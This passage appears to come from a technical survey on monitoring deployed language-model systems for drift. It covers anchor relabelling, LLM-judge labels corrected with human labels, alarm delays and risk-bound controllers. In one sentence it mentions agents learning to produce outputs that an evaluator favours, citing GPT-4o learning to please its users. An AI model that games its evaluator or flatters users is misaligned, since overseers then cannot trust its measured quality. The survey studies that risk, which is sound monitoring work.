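| Unchanged | Lower | New kinds of items, or people with new standards |

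To decide between the two explanations in the last row, current raters can relabel some old anchors, just as exam raters can rescore last year's essays. The Arena study supports this approach. Correcting each model's results with votes on other unchanged models from the same month reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Neither anchors nor the strong judge can reveal that a product has learned to produce outputs the judge favours, as GPT-4o learned to please its users. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how agents adapt to an evaluator's verdicts, notes that this can happen even with a well-calibrated evaluator. It cites Li's method as a complement but doesn't test it, and no independent team seems to have replicated Li's results.

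### Human labels in the main monitor

Zhang and colleagues correct cheap labels from an LLM judge with true labels, so they don't need to determine whether the system or the judge has changed. Their method adds this correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's error tracker. A change in the judge can make the estimated error less precise, but it can't push the false alarm rate above the set limit.

In one test, a small Qwen model answered exam and general-knowledge questions that became harder from step 200. Each step included one question with a true label and 15 labelled only by another language model. The average error since the start crossed the permitted level at step 280. The method that used both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the method that used only true labels.

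This gain is modest. The delay fell from 250 steps to 220, and each step is 16 questions, so the model still answered about 3,500 questions during the shorter delay. A better labelling model helped more. With a fixed weight on the cheap labels, the alarm came at step 528 on average with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and at step 461 with GPT-4.1. The team allowed a false-alarm rate of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

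Small changes are hard to detect even with many probes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with customer requests, 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% concept change only 11.3% of the time.

Because detection is slow, some monitors intervene unless the data show that the system is safe. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes one that calculates an upper bound on recent risk from a small random sample of labels and uses it to determine which actions to permit. This protects users sooner, but *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points out that a wide bound can trigger a fallback even when the risk is acceptable. With few labels, such a monitor would often restrict a healthy system.

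Labelling one item in 16 is feasible for exam questions with known answers. At that rate, a support assistant handling 100,000 questions a week would need 6,250 human labels a week, whereas Li's method needs 200 labelled anchors, refreshed occasionally. A team with a smaller budget could have people label a few hundred live answers a week, as Netflix did, and use the strong judge for the rest.
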